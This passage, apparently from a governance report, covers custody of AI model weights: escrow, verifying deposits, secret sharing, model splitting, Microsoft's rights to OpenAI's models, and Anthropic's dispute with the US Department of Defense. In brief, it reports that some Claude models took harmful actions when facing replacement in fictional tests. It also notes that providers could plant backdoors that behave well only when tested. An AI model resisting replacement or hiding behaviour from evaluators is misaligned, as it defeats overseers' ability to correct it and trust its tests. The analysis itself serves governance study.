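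Those sanctions also delayed the centre's purchases of testing tools, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and so was on the US list of restricted companies. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the British government has since ended the oversight committee and replaced it with supervision inside a department.

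### The regulator's own employee in Nevada

Casinos have a motive to alter a gambling machine's program, and players cannot see whether they have done so. Nevada therefore has its Gaming Control Board examine the software in gambling machines before approving them, and sends agents to casinos to check the machines in use. The agents test the machines that customers actually play, which is the step the Banbury centre found so difficult.

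Ron Harris, a slot machine expert at the board, used that check to cheat. Agents connected laptops to slot machines to confirm that the machines worked correctly. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops that altered each machine during the inspection. The machine would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet coins in a particular sequence. An accomplice later agreed to repay $7,000, her share of two illegal jackpots in Reno and at Lake Tahoe.

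By late 1994 Harris no longer needed to touch the machines. Electronic games draw their results from a formula whose output looks random, and someone who knows the formula and its current position can calculate the next result. Harris wrote a program that predicted winning plays at video poker and keno, a lottery-like game. That December he and an accomplice won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in under five minutes. The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea* reports that Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating. He received a seven-year prison sentence.

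Harris abused two kinds of access, which call for different defences. He was able to tamper with the laptops because he could change an official tool without anyone noticing, and a second person's review of every change might have prevented this. To predict results, he needed only knowledge that he could memorise. The best protection against that is a machine that stays unpredictable even to someone who has read all its code, for example because it takes its starting numbers from a physical source of randomness.

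His case shows that outside inspection adds people who can do damage, though a single crime does not show how often regulators' employees abuse their access. Developers of AI models also face this risk from their own staff. The Banbury centre tried to control it by vetting new recruits, who worked under escort until they were cleared, typically after six months. The centre removed one recruit who failed. Vetting examines a person's past, so it gives less protection against someone who turns dishonest after years in the job.

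### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced a plan for encrypting telephone calls with Clipper, a chip designed by the National Security Agency. The encryption would be strong enough to defeat ordinary eavesdroppers, but government agencies would keep a copy of every chip's key so that investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could still listen.

The plan divided each chip's key between two custodians, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury Department. The key, k, is a string of ones and zeros. The first agency would hold a random string k₁ of the same length, and the second would hold k₂, which has a one wherever k and k₁ differ and a zero wherever they agree. Anyone with both strings could work out k, but someone with only one would learn nothing about it, because every possible k would remain equally likely. A corrupt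 employee like Harris would have needed an accomplice at the other agency to decrypt a call.

Each call used a fresh key. The chip encrypted that key under k and sent it with the call, in a block of data that also identified the chip. To decrypt the call, an investigator would intercept the block, present proof of legal authority to the two agencies and combine the halves they released.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could defeat the system without attacking either agency. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. The two users could then hold an encrypted call that the escrowed keys would not open. As with Huawei's source code, the deposit was useful only if it matched what people were running.

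Critics also objected that the stored keys might be used for purposes other than the lawful wiretaps the government had announced. The keys would have been valuable to foreign spies, criminals and any official willing to exceed the law. Few customers bought the chip, and the government then proposed that private companies hold the keys instead. It promoted this partly as a way for businesses to recover their own data, and offered to relax export controls on products that included such a system.

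In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Hal Abelson and Ross Anderson, argued that these uses had conflicting requirements. A business that loses a password wants to recover its stored files and has no need for the keys to old telephone calls. Police want access to the calls as well, within hours and without the user's knowledge. A system built for the police therefore has to hold many more keys, and release them faster and more secretly, than a business would want. Clipper was never used widely enough to show how often officials would have misused the keys, but in later proposals the government added new purposes to key escrow within a few years of announcing it.

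## Placing model weights with a third party or dividing them among several

Codekeeper already sells escrow for AI models. According to its sales page, *What is AI escrow?*, it will hold a supplier's model weights, prompts, training data and credentials, and give them to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting its product. The page also notes that the provider of a base model typically keeps ownership of the weights. The sale of such contracts does not show that any developer of a closed frontier model has put its weights in escrow.

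### What a usable deposit contains

A beneficiary who receives a closed model has to run it without help from the people who built it. A usable deposit would therefore need:

- The weights of the exact version in service, in the same number format, with any fine-tuned additions.
- The configuration and the tokenizer, which is the table that converts text into the numbers the model was trained on. With the wrong tokenizer, even perfect weights produce nonsense.
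- The inference code, and a list of the outside software it needs.
- The safety filters, some of which are models with weights of their own, and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Without them the beneficiary gets a less restrained product than the one it was buying.
- Documentation that covers installation, known dangers and test results.
- Licences for any parts that belong to other companies.

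Depositing a model's weights doesn't provide the chips needed to run it. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year. Renting sixteen chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $35,000 a month at the price assumed earlier. An archive is therefore cheap, but a customer who wants to be able to take over a service within hours must also pay for idle machines or for reserved capacity at a cloud company.

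### Checking the deposit

The simplest check compares cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if a file changes. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation that works on open-source security, describes a format that lists every file in a model's bundle with its hash, and the developer signs the whole list. An escrow agent can use the signed list to confirm that nobody has altered the weights, tokenizer or configuration since the signing. But a developer could sign the wrong model, so the agent still has to find out whether the deposit matches the live service, as the inspectors in Banbury did with Huawei's code.

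At Codekeeper's highest level of verification, engineers try to rebuild and run the system in an isolated environment. Renting sixteen chips for an eight-hour test would cost less than $400, so the cost of computing is no reason to skip it. The escrow agent could ask the deposited copy and the live service the same questions and compare the answers.

An escrow agent that required output text to match exactly would reject honest deposits. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models each judged the same 50 approve-or-decline cases three times, at a setting meant to remove deliberate randomness. For the two Llama models, the decision varied in 2 of 100 combinations of model and case, but the wording of the reasons varied in 40. For the two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, the figures were 2 and 24. An agent would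 do better to compare decisions, or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and to allow for small differences.

Such a test easily catches a substituted model. The two gpt-oss versions, one much smaller than the other, disagreed on 15 of the 50 cases. If a substitute disagrees with the original 30 percent of the time, the chance that 50 independent questions all miss it is 0.7⁵⁰, or about one in 55 million. The same number of questions would miss a change that affects one answer in a thousand about 95 percent of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* warns that weights can contain hidden backdoors, and that a provider can design a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. The agent should therefore keep its questions secret. A fingerprint of the file in live use is still the surest check, if the developer allows one.

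The agent also has to repeat the check. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of bias in how language models judge venture pitches, found that one model's pattern of bias changed within a year although its name stayed the same. Providers announced changes on their websites, if at all, and nothing in the model's answers revealed them.

### What a customer would gain

Customers lose access to models more often through retirement than through bankruptcy. Ku and Siddiqui's data cover 22 models retired by three providers, a median of 16.4 months after release. *Auditing a Moving Target* found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. That notice gives customers time to switch but doesn't preserve the old model's behaviour.

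Scientists have a similar problem, because they can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. For 41.6 percent of the mentions, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

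Codekeeper advises customers to negotiate for the release of the weights if the model is retired, its price rises steeply or its performance worsens. A developer of a closed model has good reason to refuse. Developers retire models routinely, and each retirement would give a copy of recent weights to every customer with such a contract, any one of whom could leak them through carelessness.

Smaller suppliers may agree to escrow but have little to deposit. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, writes that a bankrupt supplier often controls only its own fine-tuning, while the underlying model is closed and belongs to another company. The fine-tuning is useless without that model. If the supplier built its product on an open-weight model, the deposit can be complete, because anyone can obtain the base model.

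How US bankruptcy law would treat the deposit is also uncertain. The protection for licensees described earlier covers only the kinds of intellectual property listed in the Bankruptcy Code. These include trade secrets, the category that confidential weights would fit most easily. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) calls the area "largely uncharted" and finds virtually no cases on AI assets. The 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai's parent company mainly concerned alleged fraud and business failure, so it gave courts little guidance.

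### What a regulator would gain

A regulator may want to test a model in current use, or to find out years later why a retired model made a decision. Depositing the weights with a third party helps more with the second task.

Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse a loan in 2026, and the applicant complains in 2029. The records may show the model's input and output, but an investigator would also want to rerun the model with one detail of the application changed. Ku and Siddiqui point out that Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep specified documentation for ten years, and Article 19 requires them to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article requires anyone to keep a working copy of the model.

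The successor can't simply take the old model's place. When Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with gpt-oss-120b, which the hosting company Groq recommended as its replacement, the two models disagreed on 19 of 50 decisions. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the gap. Ku and Siddiqui propose keeping a package of evidence made at the time of the decision, for use when nobody can run the original model. This is cheaper and safer than a deposit, but the package won't contain the answer to a question that nobody thought to ask in time.

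A regulator can test a current model without owning a copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that OpenMined, which builds privacy software, ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They placed a model and the institute's confidential biology questions in a secure enclave, an area of a computer sealed off from its operator. The institute couldn't see the weights, and Anthropic couldn't see the questions. The evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in place, but the method hasn't yet been scaled up to the largest models.

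### A reserve for a state or for the public

A government outside the United States might want a reserve copy of an American model because it cannot control orders like the one issued in June 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that by treating frontier AI as a security matter, the US government leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say over the consequences.

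A copy on the state's own territory would survive such an order, but the US government could forbid the deposit or stop later updates, and the copy would then become outdated. The state could also download the best open-weight model for free, without anyone's permission. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, this would provide most of the same protection. A deposit would be more useful for tasks where the gap is wider, such as computer security, but developers and the US government would be least willing to share those abilities.

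The public could be the beneficiary if a developer failed, but the developer's creditors would want to sell the weights. US law allows a bankrupt company to sell assets free of other people's claims under certain conditions, so any public right would need a firm legal basis before the insolvency. Publishing the weights would also be irreversible, whatever dangers later came to light. A public archive that kept the weights and ran the model for researchers would preserve it without giving everyone a copy, but somebody would have to pay for the archive's staff and chips.

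### Keeping retired models for their own sake

Some developers and researchers think an AI model might itself have an interest in being preserved. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly and every model deployed for significant internal use from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists.

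Anthropic's reasons include that some users value a particular old model and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. The reason it considers most speculative is that models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

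Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it, records any preferences it expresses about future models, and stores the report with the weights. It doesn't commit to acting on those preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then did both. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

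Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights is not escrow, because the company keeps the files itself, names no outside custodian and gives nobody a right to obtain them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes renewed public access to old models as a hope. The commitment also ends if the company fails, which is when a user or researcher would most need a copy elsewhere. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it still went beyond anything he had seen from other AI developers.

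Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept such a promise. *Proof of retention* suggests a way for them to check without a second copy. The developer registers a fingerprint of the model file when archiving it, then regularly publishes a short mathematical proof that it still holds a file with that fingerprint.

One simple way to do this is to divide the file into many blocks and ask the developer to prove that it has a random selection of them. If it has lost 1 percent of the blocks, checking 300 at random will reveal the loss about 95 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A developer could still pass by registering and keeping a file full of zeros, so an auditor has to confirm at the start that the file is the real model. The post calls the method strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies. For the same reason, it can't recover a model that the developer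 has lost or deleted.

### Dividing the key among several holders

Every readable deposit creates another place from which the weights could be stolen. If the developer and an escrow agent each had an independent 5 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10 percent. Codekeeper updates its deposits daily through direct connections to the systems where customers keep their AI assets, which suits prompts that change every day. For frontier weights, such a connection would create a permanent route out of the systems where the developer is trying to confine them. A developer could instead deliver each new version by hand on an encrypted disk.

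Encryption also allows several parties to share custody. No one can use the encrypted file without its key, so anyone can store it, and the parties need to divide only the key. If either agency in the Clipper plan had lost its half of a key, the other half would have been useless. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method, which divides a key among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can recover it.

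To let any three of five holders unlock the file, the person splitting the key treats it as a number s, picks two random numbers a and b, and computes f(x) = s + ax + bx², keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. Each holder receives one of the values f(1) through f(5). Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out f(0), which is s.

With the prime 17, a key of 7, a = 4 and b = 3, the five shares are 14, 10, 12, 3 and 0. The first three holders recover the key by computing 3 × 14 − 3 × 10 + 12 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. If only the first two cooperate, they know that the key is the remainder when 12 plus the third share is divided by 17. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, so every key remains equally likely. Real keys are far larger, but the arithmetic is the same.

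Any three holders can therefore unlock the file, and any three can block it by refusing, because the remaining two are too few to unlock it. The key can still be recovered if two shares are lost. The table compares this arrangement with others, on the assumption that each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of having its share stolen and the same chance of losing it.

| Arrangement | Needed to unlock | Needed to block | Lost shares it survives | Chance a thief gets the key | Chance the key is lost |
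|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Under 0.0001% | 23% |
| Any 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | About 0.0001% | 0.06% |

The figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If all five holders keep their shares in the same brand of secure device, one flaw in it could expose every share.

### Proposals for shared custody

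Concrete proposals to divide custody of frontier weights are hard to find in the legal and governance writing of 2025 and 2026. One of the more specific is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress and doesn't plan to pursue. Under this proposal, nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, would build advanced AI together. If the technology allows, each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. A forum version, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing.

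With nine equal shares of the key, any six countries could decrypt the weights. Under the note's voting rules, however, releasing the weights requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, could therefore veto a release, but it couldn't stop six other founders from decrypting the weights with their shares. The project could prevent this by requiring the American share for every decryption, but then nobody could decrypt the weights if that share were lost.

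The plan also requires that the developer keep no readable copy of the weights. Under the Forethought note's proposal, companies would build the models under contract, and a company that kept such a copy would not need the nine governments' shares. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a possible solution called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but could not use it outside approved machines until an oversight body released a key. The paper adds that several parties might have to authorise the release jointly. Model locking would work only if developers trained their models on chips built for the purpose.

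### What happens when the holders agree

Shared control of model weights is weakest when the holders decrypt them. If the holders send their key shares to one machine, its operator can keep the reassembled key. Threshold decryption, which *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) describes for another purpose, avoids this. Each holder applies its own share to the encrypted data and passes on only a partial result, so the complete key never exists in one place. But combining the partial results still produces readable weights, and anyone who can read them can copy them and never again need the other holders' consent.

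The holders can keep joint control only if decryption happens inside hardware whose memory none of them can read. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a model's provider can do this on a machine that someone else operates. The machine sends evidence of its hardware and software, tied to a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old reply. If the evidence matches what the provider has approved, a key server sends the key into protected memory, where the software uses it to decrypt the weights. Several holders could each demand such evidence before contributing a share. They would then rely on the chip's manufacturer and on the approved software, which must not let anyone copy the weights out.

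*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described joint control of a model through protected hardware as hypothetical. The trial with Anthropic and the UK institute has since demonstrated it on a small scale, for a single evaluation. Rival governments would also have to trust the building and the machines in it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre, verified by both sides, where computations can be run without revealing secrets to either. According to the paper, a verification scheme that includes such a centre could be possible within a few years with serious effort.

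### Splitting the network itself

The parties could instead divide the model so that nobody ever has all of it. Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). In their example, Alice has the first layer of a network and Bob has the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections for Alice's layer. Neither can use or train the model unless the other takes part each time.

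Bob could try to replace Alice's layer by training a new one. Martic and colleagues measured how much training this would take, assuming that the attacker has all the training data and every part of the model except the missing one. They trained a network, reset one part to random values, and retrained until it performed as well as before. They then divided the amount of retraining by the amount of training originally needed to reach that performance. A result of 1 means that the attacker gains nothing from having the rest of the model, and a result near 0 means that the missing part gives almost no protection.

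Fully recovering the performance of two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, took about 40 percent as much training as the original. Recovering lower levels of performance often took much less. The number of missing parameters made little difference. Versions of AlexNet that differed about tenfold in size needed a similar share of their original training to rebuild. A party therefore can't assume that holding a larger share of the parameters gives it more control over the model.

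Game-playing networks were harder to rebuild. They learn from their own play, and a network with a missing layer plays badly, so it gathers poor experience. When the researchers gave one of these networks the stored experience of the intact version, rebuilding it became much easier. An attacker who had saved many of a language model's good answers might have a similar advantage.

If rebuilding a missing part took 40 percent of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, it would cost about $31 million. That would deter most criminals, but perhaps not a state or a rival developer. The 40 percent figure is an upper limit, and the real one could be far lower. Martic and colleagues stress that they tried only a few methods and that faster ones probably exist. They also found it easier to restore most of the performance in ResNet50, which has connections that skip over layers, than in AlexNet,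 which has none. Today's language models also use such connections.

Splitting a model also slows it down when the parties are far apart. Each token would have to pass through both parties' layers before the model could start on the next. If a round trip between them takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 50 seconds longer. Martic and colleagues preferred splitting to computing on encrypted numbers because the encrypted methods of 2018 multiplied the computing required by at least 24, and in some cases by more than 1,000. By 2024, little work had followed on using splitting for shared control, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still called for further proofs of concept.

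## Investors, cloud hosts and governments with claims on a developer's weights

Dividing the key to a frontier model among several governments is still a proposal, but developers have already given other organisations rights or access to their models. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, cloud companies run closed models on their own machines, and the US Department of Defense has used a version of Claude on its own systems. Several of these relationships have become strained since 2023, which provides some evidence of how much each kind of access helps its holder in a dispute.

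### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The decision surprised Microsoft, Jones reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (2023). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold access to its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly sought to reassure customers, writing in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need" for its plans. Within days he announced that Altman, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and some of their colleagues would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

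They never took up the jobs, because the board reinstated Altman after hundreds of employees threatened to leave. Windows Central quotes Nadella's later account of Microsoft's position: "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He added that he did not want any customer to worry, even if OpenAI disappeared the next day.

This was plausible for the models OpenAI had already finished. Azure was running them, so Microsoft could have kept serving customers as long as its licence remained in force, and its engineers could probably have fine-tuned the models too. Making a successor would have been much harder without the people who knew how OpenAI trained its models, and Nadella's offer to Altman's team suggests that he recognised this. The licence also gave Microsoft no say in who ran OpenAI. According to Jones, Nadella responded to the dismissal by vowing to change how OpenAI was governed.

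The companies published more precise terms in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. OpenAI (2025) describes Microsoft's rights as follows:

- Models and products. The rights last through 2032. They include models made after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, subject to safety guardrails that the companies did not spell out.
- Confidential research methods. The rights end when an independent panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, or after 2030 if that comes first. Models that OpenAI intends only for research or for its own staff fall under these terms.
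- Model architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code. OpenAI does not count these as research methods and states that Microsoft keeps its rights to them.

This wording has caused some confusion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would have no access to the weights and core architecture of some models, while the commentator Lockwood found it unclear whether Microsoft kept both kinds of rights on different terms. The most natural reading is that Microsoft has rights to the weights of released models through 2032 and to the weights of internal models for a shorter time. The difference could matter a lot if OpenAI keeps its strongest models for its own use.

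The October agreement also changed who could end Microsoft's rights. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone had previously decided when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature announcement. The new panel took that decision away from OpenAI. In return for wider rights, Microsoft agreed that if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. To enforce those thresholds, OpenAI would have to find out about a breach and act on it, as Moonshot would with the revenue limit in its licence.

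Until April 2026 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had to sell programming access to them through Azure. Those terms gave Microsoft a right to stop others, which a copy of the weights would not provide. When OpenAI agreed a $50 billion cloud deal with Amazon, Microsoft considered suing both companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by Quartz (2026). It instead settled for a new agreement, announced on 27 April, under which its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products from any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement does not mention research methods or the panel of experts.

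Microsoft now has more influence as a shareholder and supplier than as a holder of model rights. Its stake in OpenAI fell from about 27 percent to 24 percent in the year to September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Its agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion that quarter, almost 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, so a complete break would hurt both companies.

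### Closed models on other companies' clouds

When a cloud company hosts a closed model on ordinary servers, its administrators could in principle read the weights in memory, and only the contract and the company's internal controls prevent them from doing so. NVIDIA's scheme is meant to prevent such access by releasing the key to the weights only to protected hardware. Microsoft and OpenAI do not say in either of their two announcements who holds the keys or whether Azure's staff could read the weights, so a customer cannot tell from the announcements whether the weights are protected by hardware or only by the contract and internal controls.

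Hosting can also deny the developer access to its own model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, reaches the Department of Defense through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a main contractor, and cloud companies and the department test it before approving it. After that, according to evidence the government did not contest, Anthropic cannot access the model, change it or shut it down. It cannot see the department's prompts either. A monitoring program scores the prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything.

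By contrast, Anthropic supplied Claude Fable 5 to the public in a way that let it cut off every customer in one evening. A developer can therefore have complete control over one model and none over another, depending on who operates the machines.

Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, reports that Microsoft plans to let companies license and adapt the weights of MAI, its own family of models, but run the result only in Azure. A business that had paid to adapt a model would need Microsoft's consent to run it elsewhere, even if Azure closed its account. This is nearly the opposite of escrow, which exists to free a customer from a supplier that fails.

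### Claude and the US Department of Defense

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Department of Defense, which the government also calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California calls these restrictions purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

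In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. The department held that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should have a veto over them.

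At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with the department. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to put its orders first, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

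Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that his order had no statutory basis. On 3 March the government issued formal designations under two different laws. Because it chose this route, the resulting lawsuits did not test whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to hand over a model or to train one without restrictions.

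#### Can a supplier alter or disable an installed model?

The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company believed someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases or backdoors, and of "drift", in which the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

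Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They explained that an installed model is static and that Anthropic cannot send it a small update, as a software company can with an ordinary program. Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department then tests before deciding whether to install it.

In court, the government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a future model before delivering it. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company planned to do this or that the department's tests would miss it.

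The concession deserves some weight because the government had strong reasons to contest the point. However, the evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, and no independent expert had examined the system. The remaining worry about future models is technically reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of closed models and to any organisation that receives a copy of the weights without having supervised the training.

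#### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The court also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first of the two laws, which covers the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin read this definition as covering covert attacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms.

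On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court did not think this law required malicious intent, though the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did.

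The appeals court accepted that the government had abandoned its claim about installed models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. The court also pointed to times when Claude had refused government requests. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had already resolved the issue.

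The two courts therefore disagree more about how much risk the law requires than about the technology. According to the evidence in the California case, an "update" to Claude Gov is a new model that the department can reject. But if it rejects every new model, it is left with an old one, so the supplier still has some power over the department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues in the government's favor that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

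That reasoning has few obvious limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that warns it will suspend service if the government does not pay would become a supply chain risk. In a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that developers will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. They also argue that Hegseth announced his decision first and had the reasons written afterwards.

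On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Although Anthropic won in California, the department can keep the company's products out of its own contracts until a court overturns the September ruling. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

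Anthropic could not have switched off the installed model, and might never have learned that the department was using it for a prohibited purpose. But the department could not ignore the contract, because it relied on contractors and cloud companies that had their own agreements to keep, and it needed Anthropic's cooperation to get better models later. Any refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude Gov would also have remained in the weights, whatever the contract allowed.

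### Access for evaluators and courts

The Department of Defense tests Claude Gov by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with human responses and baseline results. Anthropic answers the testers' questions but does not supervise them. The department has strong leverage because it can refuse to install a model that fails. Most outside evaluators lack this power. The UK institute did not see the weights in its trial with Anthropic.

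Courts often decide technical questions without examining the technology. Judge Lin relied on written statements about how Claude Gov works, and neither side needed to show her the weights. When a US lawsuit does depend on source code, judges commonly let the other side's experts read it in a supervised room, on a computer with no network connection and with strict limits on printing. The experts may use what they learn only for that case.

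An evaluator or expert working under such rules can discover a fault but cannot keep the model running, alter it for their own use or check it again a year later without renewed permission. Supervised access also puts far fewer copies at risk. But people still remember what they saw, and the Nevada inspector who predicted keno results needed only that knowledge. Unlike an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill, a court can order the developer to provide further access and punish a refusal.

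### Which claim prevails

| Claim | What it allows | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual right | Demanding access, or demanding that others respect limits on use | A breach that nobody detects, a new law or order, or a renegotiation |
| Working copy | Running the model at once, and altering it if the weights are readable | Loss of chips or staff, an enforceable order, or a better model elsewhere |
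| Decryption key | Refusing to let encrypted copies start | A readable copy anywhere else |
| Legal power to compel | Ordering any of the other holders to act or stop | A court ruling, or a holder beyond the government's reach |

Someone with a working copy of a model's weights can keep using it in breach of contract while the other side gathers evidence and goes to court, which may take months. A developer that cannot see how its model is used may never have a case to bring. Contracts work better against large companies with assets and reputations to lose. Microsoft's exclusive licence was valuable enough that OpenAI negotiated its way out of it.

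A decryption key prevails over a copy only as long as that copy stays encrypted.

A government can override all three claims if it can identify the holders and enforce its orders against them. Anthropic complied with the order of 12 June within hours, even though it had contracts with its customers and held both the weights and the machines. Courts can restrain this power, as Lin did, but her first order in the Defense Department case came on 26 March, almost a month after the government told agencies and contractors to drop Anthropic. By then, several agencies had removed Claude from their systems.

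## How weights, code and know-how leave a developer

Microsoft, the cloud companies and the US Department of Defense got access to AI models by agreement with the developers. Others have obtained weights, code or technical knowledge without permission. Some companies have allegedly reproduced some of a closed model's capabilities by sending it millions of questions.

### Who might steal weights, and how

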